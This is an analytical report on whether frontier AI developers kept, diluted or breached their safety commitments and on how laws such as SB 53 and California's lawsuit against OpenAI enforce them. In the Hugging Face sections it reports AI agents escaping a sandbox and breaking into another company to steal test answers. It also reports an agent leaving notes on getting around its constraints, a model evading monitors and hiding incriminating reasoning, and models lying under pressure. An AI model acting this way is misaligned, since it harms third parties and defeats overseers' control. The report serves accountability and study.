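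Promises to share information remain especially hard to check. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement under which members would tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 it reported that members had done so, but did not disclose which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident they had reported. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that any particular company has kept the agreement.

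## AI safety promises kept, changed and missed

Since 2025, several frontier developers have reached or come close to the point where their own rules require them to delay a product.

### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy was, according to Williams and Freund, a public promise not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards. The policy required Anthropic to apply protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

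Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, so it applied ASL-3 when it released the model. The measures included tighter security, as well as classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic later wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, and that even an extensive laboratory trial had given ambiguous results, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic could have used that ambiguity as an excuse to do nothing, but it kept its promise, at what it called "reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

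Anthropic had also made the promise easier to keep with two changes that weakened it, whatever their merits. Under the original policy, Anthropic was to define its tests for the next level of danger by the time it developed a model needing ASL-3. It withdrew that commitment on March 31, 2025, less than two months before the release, reasoning that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. On May 14, eight days before the release, it narrowed the security standard. ASL-3 had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. According to Anthropic's changelog, the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that would-be bioweapon makers were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it anyway.

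### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's written promise was stricter. It required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards to match. That requirement applied in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown that followed as required by the framework, and as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

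The two-week training pause is poor evidence that OpenAI kept this promise, because it apparently began before the promise came due. OpenAI described the pause on August 18 as already over, so it must have started by August 4. OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until the night of August 6. *Path to Astra* confirms the order of events. OpenAI paused the training after the Hugging Face incident, in which another of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and used the time to secure OpenAI's own systems.

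Because Astra might be rated Critical, OpenAI paused Astra work that fell short of its new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On August 18, a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold. The largest training run, meant for future versions of Astra, resumed on August 28. OpenAI said the new monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and that the tighter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

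Whether this counted as a halt depends on how one reads the promise. Some Astra training continued because it already met the new controls. OpenAI could argue that its duty to halt ended almost as soon as it arose, because it had specified those controls. But the framework itself contained no Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, had pointed out this gap. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

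OpenAI also judged for itself that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In its tests, the model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and OpenAI had other safeguards to back up those refusals. But OpenAI disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to, and was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating reasoning. On a generous reading, OpenAI seems to have kept its promise. In its favour, it acted when it could not yet rule out the Critical level, 25 days before it confirmed the rating.

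There is some evidence that this willingness to delay continued after Astra. At the end of September, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that the next model, GPT-6.1, was likely to be late.

### Restraint without a promise

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's framework did not require this restriction, so it was not another promise kept. The version of the framework adopted that February has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research, but none for hacking. The earlier version had no formal threshold for hacking either, only a commitment to keep assessing the ability.

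Under another clause that might have applied, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But a model counts as highly capable only if it can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in certain sensitive fields, so skill at hacking would not be enough. Anthropic therefore gave up sales its framework allowed, at least until June, when it publicly released a model of the same class with added safeguards.

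In mid-August, after the summer's security incidents, Anthropic took the position that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, it paused some training anyway (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Six months earlier, it had abandoned its general promise to pause.

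These cases make the kept promises harder to interpret. If Anthropic will restrict a model without having promised to, it might also have protected Opus 4 without a policy. OpenAI would presumably have secured its systems after the Hugging Face incident whatever its framework required. Even without a promise, a company has reasons not to release a product that could be used to attack its customers. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better classifiers, which is plausible, but nobody can observe what it would have done without the policy.

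### The February 2026 revision

In the third version of its policy, effective February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, which it had never had to act on. It also changed much else in the policy.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards | Delay promised only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
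| Protection of model weights from the most capable states | Required at higher levels of ability | Recommended to the industry as a whole |
| Automated AI research | Safety argument required once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | One higher threshold, at which a model could compress two years of progress into one |
| Weapons safeguards already in place | Required | Anthropic will maintain or improve them |
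| Public reports | Reports on models' abilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic had loosened the exception for careless competitors before version 3.0. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 text let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any case in which another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to act. Version 3.0 starts with weaker safeguards and has Anthropic raise them if competitors are careful or far behind, whereas earlier versions started with strict safeguards that Anthropic could lower if competitors were careless.

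The two remaining promises to delay will seldom apply. One requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The other requires strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, so it does not apply if even one of them has been careless.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Competition was Anthropic's main argument but not its only one. The company had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But the evidence was ambiguous, and American politics moved towards promoting AI. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest security standards alone. A research report it cites describes protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states as "currently not possible".

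Another reason concerns honesty, because a company that is penalised for finding danger has a reason not to look very hard. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could mean a ruinous delay. Gallagher quotes this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and adds that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

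#### The critics

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. Under the definitions used here, the change was a dilution, because Anthropic revised the text before it had to choose between pausing and going ahead without adequate safeguards. The complaint still has force, because Anthropic had benefited for more than two years from a promise that many people took to be firm, and had not corrected them. Those who relied on the promise had no protection like the FTC's rule on retroactive changes.

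Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Doing so would have been a scandal under the old policy, but under the new one Anthropic can say in a published report that the risk is too high, explain why it is going ahead, and attract much less attention. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on what its competitors do, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should be campaigning harder for it.

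They still prefer that Anthropic retreated openly, because they think the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which they already thought unlikely, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the existing danger. This is a good argument for candour, but in making it they also concede that the old promise was never worth as much as it appeared to be.

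### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also left themselves room to respond to competitors. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements after a release by a less careful competitor. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, and must keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

That last condition limits how far a company can lower its safeguards. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and two companies with OpenAI's clause both start at 8. Neither can use the other to justify weaker safeguards, because neither has fallen below 8. If a third company releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3, both may drop as low as just above 3, but only if this adds little to the overall risk.

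OpenAI could also reach the same result less conspicuously. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have already released, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group could accept a weaker safeguard because similar help is available elsewhere, without OpenAI invoking the clause that requires a public announcement.

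Google DeepMind's clause is broader. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The clause can apply before a competitor releases anything, sets no minimum level of protection and requires no announcement. Both clauses are dilutions because they make a company's promise about its own conduct depend partly on what others do.

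Such clauses can also raise standards. Anthropic now promises a "significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if the safeguard is clearly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. But it does not promise to delay a model until it has matched the safeguard.

### Google's late documents

In the White House commitments of 2023, Google promised to publish a report on each significant new model it released, covering the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on March 25, 2025 without one, and published a short report on April 16. Google said the release was experimental and that documentation would come with the full launch.

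*TIME* reported that sixty British parliamentarians accused Google that August of breaking its commitments, and that Google replied it was honouring them. The commitments set no deadline, so whether Google broke them depends on whether an experimental model that anyone can use counts as released. It should count, because the report is meant to inform people about a model's risks, and they face the same risks whatever the company calls the launch. Google therefore breached its commitments, though the breach was brief and is disputed.

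A similar dispute arose in February 2026. Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, who writes about the findings of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, Google first told the group that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later added that it had done further evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which led the group to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If Google did carry out the further evaluations, it may have kept its promise without showing anyone that it had.

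### xAI's deadline and its 50% limit

In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework for the Paris deadline that consisted largely of placeholders. The company said it would finish the framework within three months, missed that date too, and published a fuller version in August. A draft without working rules does not meet the Seoul commitment, so xAI was in breach for six months.

xAI's August framework set an unusually exact limit by ruling out deployment of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. One week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may matter more in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI's next flagship model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

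This is the clearest breach of the group, assuming the framework made no exception for coding models. Outsiders could identify it because xAI had set a numerical threshold and they could compare the model's score with it. A company that had promised only to release "sufficiently honest" models could have released the same model without contradicting itself.

### OpenAI's computing power for alignment

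On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. Suppose a company with 100 units of computing power promises 20 of them, then doubles its supply every year. After four years it has 1,600 units, and the promised 20 have fallen from 20% of the total to 1.25%.

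Even so, the team apparently did not get its share. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more and had never given it 20%. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still spend the promised amount on similar research. But OpenAI's handling of the promise was a lapse, because the team that was to receive the computing power no longer exists and OpenAI has published no account of the spending.

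### Counting the outcomes

The table counts each promise once. It leaves out Mythos and Anthropic's September pause because no promise applied, and Deep Think because the facts are unclear. It also omits two disputes that depend on California law, one over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and the other over risk ratings missing from OpenAI's later releases. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes both disputes.

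| Promise | Came due | Outcome | What keeping it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 | May 2025 | Kept | Classifiers and better security |
| OpenAI: halt Astra until it had specified Critical safeguards | August 2026 | Kept, on a generous reading | Weeks of delay and costly monitoring |
| Anthropic: define tests for the next level | By May 2025 | Dilution | Research on abilities no model yet had |
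| Anthropic: guard weights against more kinds of insider | May 2025 | Dilution | Tighter control over employees |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Not yet | Dilution | Possibly an indefinite halt |
| OpenAI: safeguards whatever competitors do | Not yet | Dilution | Losing customers to a careless competitor |
| Google DeepMind: the same | Not yet | Dilution | The same |
| Google: report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Breach, disputed | Finishing a document earlier |
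| xAI: safety framework | February 2025 | Breach | Writing a document |
| xAI: no model above 50% on MASK | August 2025 | Breach | Withholding or retraining a model |
| OpenAI: computing power for alignment | By July 2027 | Lapse | A fifth of its 2023 supply |

That makes two promises kept, five diluted, three breached and one lapsed. Two in 11 is not a reliable estimate of how often companies keep their promises, because journalists and watchdogs write about trouble. The many times a developer tested a model on time and released it without incident are not counted. Breaches inside a company may also remain unknown. The count also depends on how one divides the cases. If Anthropic's three revisions counted as one, and the two clauses about competitors as another, there would be two dilutions instead of five.

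Differences in disclosure also distort the comparison. Three of the five dilutions are Anthropic's, partly because it publishes a log of changes to its policy. A company that rewrote its policy without publishing a log would look more consistent than it was.

Still, the type of failure seems to depend on the type of promise. The three breached promises concerned a document or a number, while the dilutions mostly removed obligations that might have become very expensive. This is partly due to the definitions, since outsiders can recognise a breach only if the promise was fairly exact. But the promises xAI and Google missed required little more than some writing, so the companies seem more likely to have given them low priority than to have missed them to protect profits.

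### Telling learning from retreat

Companies wrote their first frameworks for models that did not yet exist, so some of the rules were bound to be wrong, and holding a company to a test it knows is bad would not protect anyone. Anthropic's 2023 policy required testers to use 1% of a model's computing power to draw out its hidden abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort that real attackers would make, because fixed methods go out of date. It had also planned to apply stricter safeguards automatically if a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In the same revision, it concluded that this ability, at the level it had described, would not justify those safeguards, and decided that it would run more tests instead.

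The difficulty is that a company can describe almost any retreat as learning. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the same reason would have led the company to change the rule if the change had cost it money. Outsiders cannot run that experiment, but they can look for signs:

- whether the reason concerns the danger or the safeguards, as opposed to cost or competitors
- whether the company learned it after making the promise
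- whether the change came just before the old rule would have applied
- whether the new rule protects against the same harm about as well

OpenAI's new monitoring passes the test easily. The company learned from the Hugging Face incident that its research systems were less secure than it had thought, and it responded with rules that made its work slower and more expensive.

Anthropic's change to its insider rule is harder to judge. The company's stated reason concerned the danger and may well be correct. But Anthropic could have worked out much earlier that few of its employees were able to steal a model, and it changed the rule eight days before the rule would have applied to Opus 4. The timing may be innocent, since people tend to find the faults in a security standard when they have to implement it. An outside review before the change would have helped settle the matter.

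Anthropic made the February 2026 revision partly because it had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. That is a good reason to replace fixed levels with a broader argument about risk, but not to go ahead when that argument fails. Anthropic gave competition and the lack of regulation as its reasons for dropping the pause. It cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

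By this test, dropping the pause commitment was a retreat, even if a defensible one, because the new rule gives less protection against the same harm. Anthropic could reply that this change also followed from learning something about safety, namely that governments would not act and that a pause by one company would therefore reduce the danger less than it had hoped. That is partly fair, because the original plan did rely on governments. But competitors were already racing in 2023, and the policy's own exception shows that Anthropic had considered what a reckless competitor might do.

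Anthropic has since accepted a version of the test for itself. It says it will "strive to avoid" lowering the goals in its safety roadmap simply because it cannot reach them, and it has promised to keep old roadmaps online. By July 2026 it had revised the policy four more times, and its page of policy versions links to marked-up copies showing the changes in the first three of those revisions.

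## Legal enforcement of AI safety promises

Anthropic enforces these rules on itself, but some AI safety promises also have legal force. Consumer protection law forbids companies from misleading people about their products. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Prosecutors have only begun to use these laws against frontier developers.

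### The FTC's power over AI pledges

The promises that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 carried no penalties. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* argued that the FTC could enforce them anyway, using its authority over deceptive business practices. Senior executives had endorsed the promises in public, and companies including Microsoft and OpenAI had repeated them on their own websites. The FTC can act on a promise wherever a company makes it, even in a blog post, and it had brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor's voluntary privacy principles. The law firm conceded that some of the AI promises used loose words such as "developing" and "prioritizing". But loose wording is only a partial defence, because the FTC considers the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer.

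It is harder to show that a safety promise is material to consumers' choices. Suppose someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot that drafts letters, and the developer skips a promised test of whether the chatbot would help with biological weapons. The letters are no worse, and the subscriber faces the same danger as people who never subscribed. The FTC would have to argue that the subscriber might have chosen another chatbot if the developer had been honest about the test.

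The FTC starts with an advantage because it presumes that express claims are material, and that presumption generally extends to claims about health and safety. A developer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that hardly any customers read its safety framework. That defence would be weaker if the customer were a bank that runs the developer's agents on its own network, because the bank would care whether the developer can control them.

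Kelley Drye predicted that the FTC would probably enforce the White House promises. More than three years later, the agency does not appear to have brought a case over a frontier developer's broken safety commitment.

State attorneys general, who have nearly the same powers over deception, have been more active. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its deceptive trade practices law. Texas sued in October, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although its safeguards were failing to protect users, including children. According to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026), Texas wants up to $10,000 per violation, a court-appointed expert to approve new models, and to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

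Materiality is easier to prove in these cases, because a parent choosing a chatbot for a child cares whether its safeguards work. But the cases concern harm to a product's users, so they do not test whether a state can enforce a promise to hold back a dangerous model.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 avoids the problem of materiality by making the framework itself binding. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers must then follow their frameworks and must not mislead anyone about whether they have. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity,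 without showing that any customer relied on the framework.

Under SB 53, the developer decides what its safety framework contains. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summarised the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The developer may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore prohibits a company from breaking its promise but allows it to weaken the promise openly.

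The penalty is small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 17.5 hours. Suppose a promised safety test would delay a release by a week and cost the developer $10 million in sales. Even if it were certain to pay a $1 million penalty, it would save $9 million by skipping the test. Several violations, bad publicity or a court order could change that calculation.

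The law also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), they generally have 15 days to report unauthorised access or loss of control that leads to injury or damage, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports could reveal some failures that outsiders would otherwise miss, but developers may never report an incident that harms nobody.

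### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the company's first launch of a model it treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", according to the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

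OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog, argued that the model's High rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have met it before release.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". It said it required these safeguards only when High hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and the company's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

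The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI may have intended the narrower meaning all along. But it published the clarification in the system card released with the model, when it already needed that meaning to justify the release. If the wording was unclear, OpenAI could have revised it before the release. Depending on how a court read the original text, OpenAI either broke its promise or weakened it by reinterpreting it.

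Deception law holds a company to any reasonable reading of an ambiguous statement, but courts may not read safety frameworks so strictly. SB 53 also excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception would help a company that sincerely misread its own framework against a charge of misleading the public, but it would not necessarily excuse the company for failing to follow the framework.

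The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public penalty appears to have followed, so the dispute has not produced a ruling on who decides what an unclear framework means.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which according to Forlini is the one SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI commits to assessing each new model for four risks: hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI assigns the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier determines which safeguards the company must apply.

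By mid-September OpenAI had made three major releases under the new framework: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project found no risk tiers in the system cards for any of them and alleged at least three violations. Each release had four risks to assess, so 12 ratings were missing. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if California counted each release as a violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing rating.

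OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It told *Fortune* that the Preparedness Framework was still the "foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular regulations. OpenAI had published assessments of these models under the framework, including one that rated Astra Critical for hacking.

This answers only part of the complaint. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so an assessment under that framework cannot replace the missing tier. OpenAI also had more reason to assess loss of control than any other risk, because its agents had escaped a test environment that July.

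Outsiders cannot tell from the system cards whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally without publishing them or never assigned them at all, but the attorney general could demand the records. If OpenAI did assign them, its legal position depends on whether the framework required publication. Never assigning them would be a more serious problem, because the tiers were supposed to determine the safeguards.

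This allegation is easier to judge than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, which requires expert judgement about whether the model has long-range autonomy. Anyone can search three system cards for a rating, just as anyone can check whether a company missed the deadline for its Seoul framework.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The incident that led to California's lawsuit began as a safety test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well AI agents could hack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general described what happened next in a letter to OpenAI, drawing on published accounts.

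OpenAI had removed the classifiers that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. They escaped through a software vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to their test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers.

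The letter also cites reports of earlier warning signs. An agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, explaining how to get around OpenAI's internal constraints. In some earlier tests, monitoring systems had been offline. OpenAI did not notice the escape during the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, and OpenAI then established that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

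The known damage was limited. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data or services.

The 15 attorneys general wrote on August 3 that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws. They demanded that it preserve its records and asked it to stop tests of this type until it showed that it could run them safely. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. California announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30.

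### California's lawsuit

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company the foundation controls, on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of their escape for weeks. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

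#### The statements in dispute

California alleges that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and containing its models were misleading. OpenAI said it closely monitored its models and, according to the complaint, assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during experimental tests. It also said it tested models in secure sandboxes strong enough to prevent them from escaping and causing damage. The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its security was inadequate.

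These were claims about OpenAI's current practices, so California does not have to prove that the company broke a promise about a future model. The argument resembles the FTC's first case against Twitter. In both cases, an intrusion gave outsiders evidence about a security claim they could not have checked themselves.

A successful attack does not prove that a security claim was deceptive, because even good security can fail. California will have a stronger case if it can show that OpenAI knew its sandboxes or monitoring were inadequate while assuring people otherwise. The earlier warning signs may help show this, but OpenAI could argue that they did not reveal the particular weakness its agents exploited.

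The investigation has already produced nonpublic information. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered its subpoenas mostly with published information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

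#### The laws California used

The complaint's caption cites California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It does not cite SB 53. California could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because violating another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But news accounts of the case, including *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), mention only the unfair competition and nuisance claims.

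SB 53 may have been a poor fit for the Hugging Face incident, which fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The duty to follow a published framework might still have applied. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (2026) reports that experts questioned in July whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for large-scale internal use. A claim based on those safeguards could have reopened the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and what the framework meant.

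California could win its nuisance claim without proving that OpenAI misled anyone. The claim concerns interference with rights the public shares, and California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on computers connected to the internet. A company could therefore face such a claim even if it had never promised to test its models safely.

California wants the court to stop the alleged practices and to make the defendants repay improperly obtained money, surrender profits and each pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. The two defendants together would owe at most $400,000 if it counted 80 incidents, or at most $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

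#### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also said it had worked constructively with the attorney general, contrary to the allegation that it had obstructed the investigation.

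Other companies' problems would not excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI. But they could matter to the claim that its practices were unfair, if OpenAI could show that it took at least as much care as the rest of the industry.

Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated the accusations in a November 22 newsletter, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling had been reported by then, less than a week after California filed the case.

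Four nonprofits had filed a separate case on November 12 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the Unfair Competition Law and cites incidents at several developers. Private organisations can therefore try to use this law without waiting for a regulator, though a court may decide they are not entitled to sue.

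#### A promise made to the attorney general

California had obtained a different kind of safety promise from OpenAI in October 2025. After negotiations over the company's new corporate structure, Attorney General Bonta announced that the state had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)).

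Companies usually have more reason to keep a promise made to a regulator than one made in a press release. But people can disagree about much of what a duty to prioritise safety requires. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) describes the Hugging Face attack as a sign that OpenAI's nonprofit parent may not be supervising the company as independently as was intended under the restructuring agreements. That is a critic's assessment, and a failure to prevent one attack would not by itself show that OpenAI had failed to prioritise safety.

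### Europe, New York and investors

The European Union can penalise a developer for inadequate safety work even if the developer never promised to do that work. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the SB 53 maximum for one violation.

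New York's RAISE Act is closer to SB 53. From January 1, 2027, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Illinois has passed a similar law that will also require outside audits.

A company can also be liable for misleading its investors. Materiality may be easier to establish here than in a consumer case, because a safety failure can lead to lawsuits, delays and lost sales. In a 2019 privacy case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle charges that it had described misuse of users' data as a possibility when it knew that misuse had already occurred.

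Courts often treat broad statements of principle as too vague for investors to rely on. A developer that told investors it was "committed to safety" would probably face little legal risk. It would face more if it made a specific claim that it knew was false, such as that every dangerous test ran in an isolated sandbox.

### Whether legal force makes companies promise less

A company that faces penalties only for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less. The FTC's case against Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers' phones, showed this incentive in privacy. The table shows where AI developers have the same incentive.

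| Law | What can make a developer liable | Maximum penalty | Does a smaller promise reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, deception | Misleading consumers on a material point | Usually no fine for a first violation | Yes |
| SB 53 | Breaking its framework or misleading people about compliance | $1 million per violation | Yes, though it must publish a framework |
| Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices | $2,500 per violation in state cases, plus repayment | Partly |
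| Public nuisance | Interfering with rights that the public shares | Court-ordered changes | No |
| EU AI Act | Failing to meet the law's safety duties | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mostly no |
| Securities law | Misleading investors on a material point | Damages or fines | Yes |

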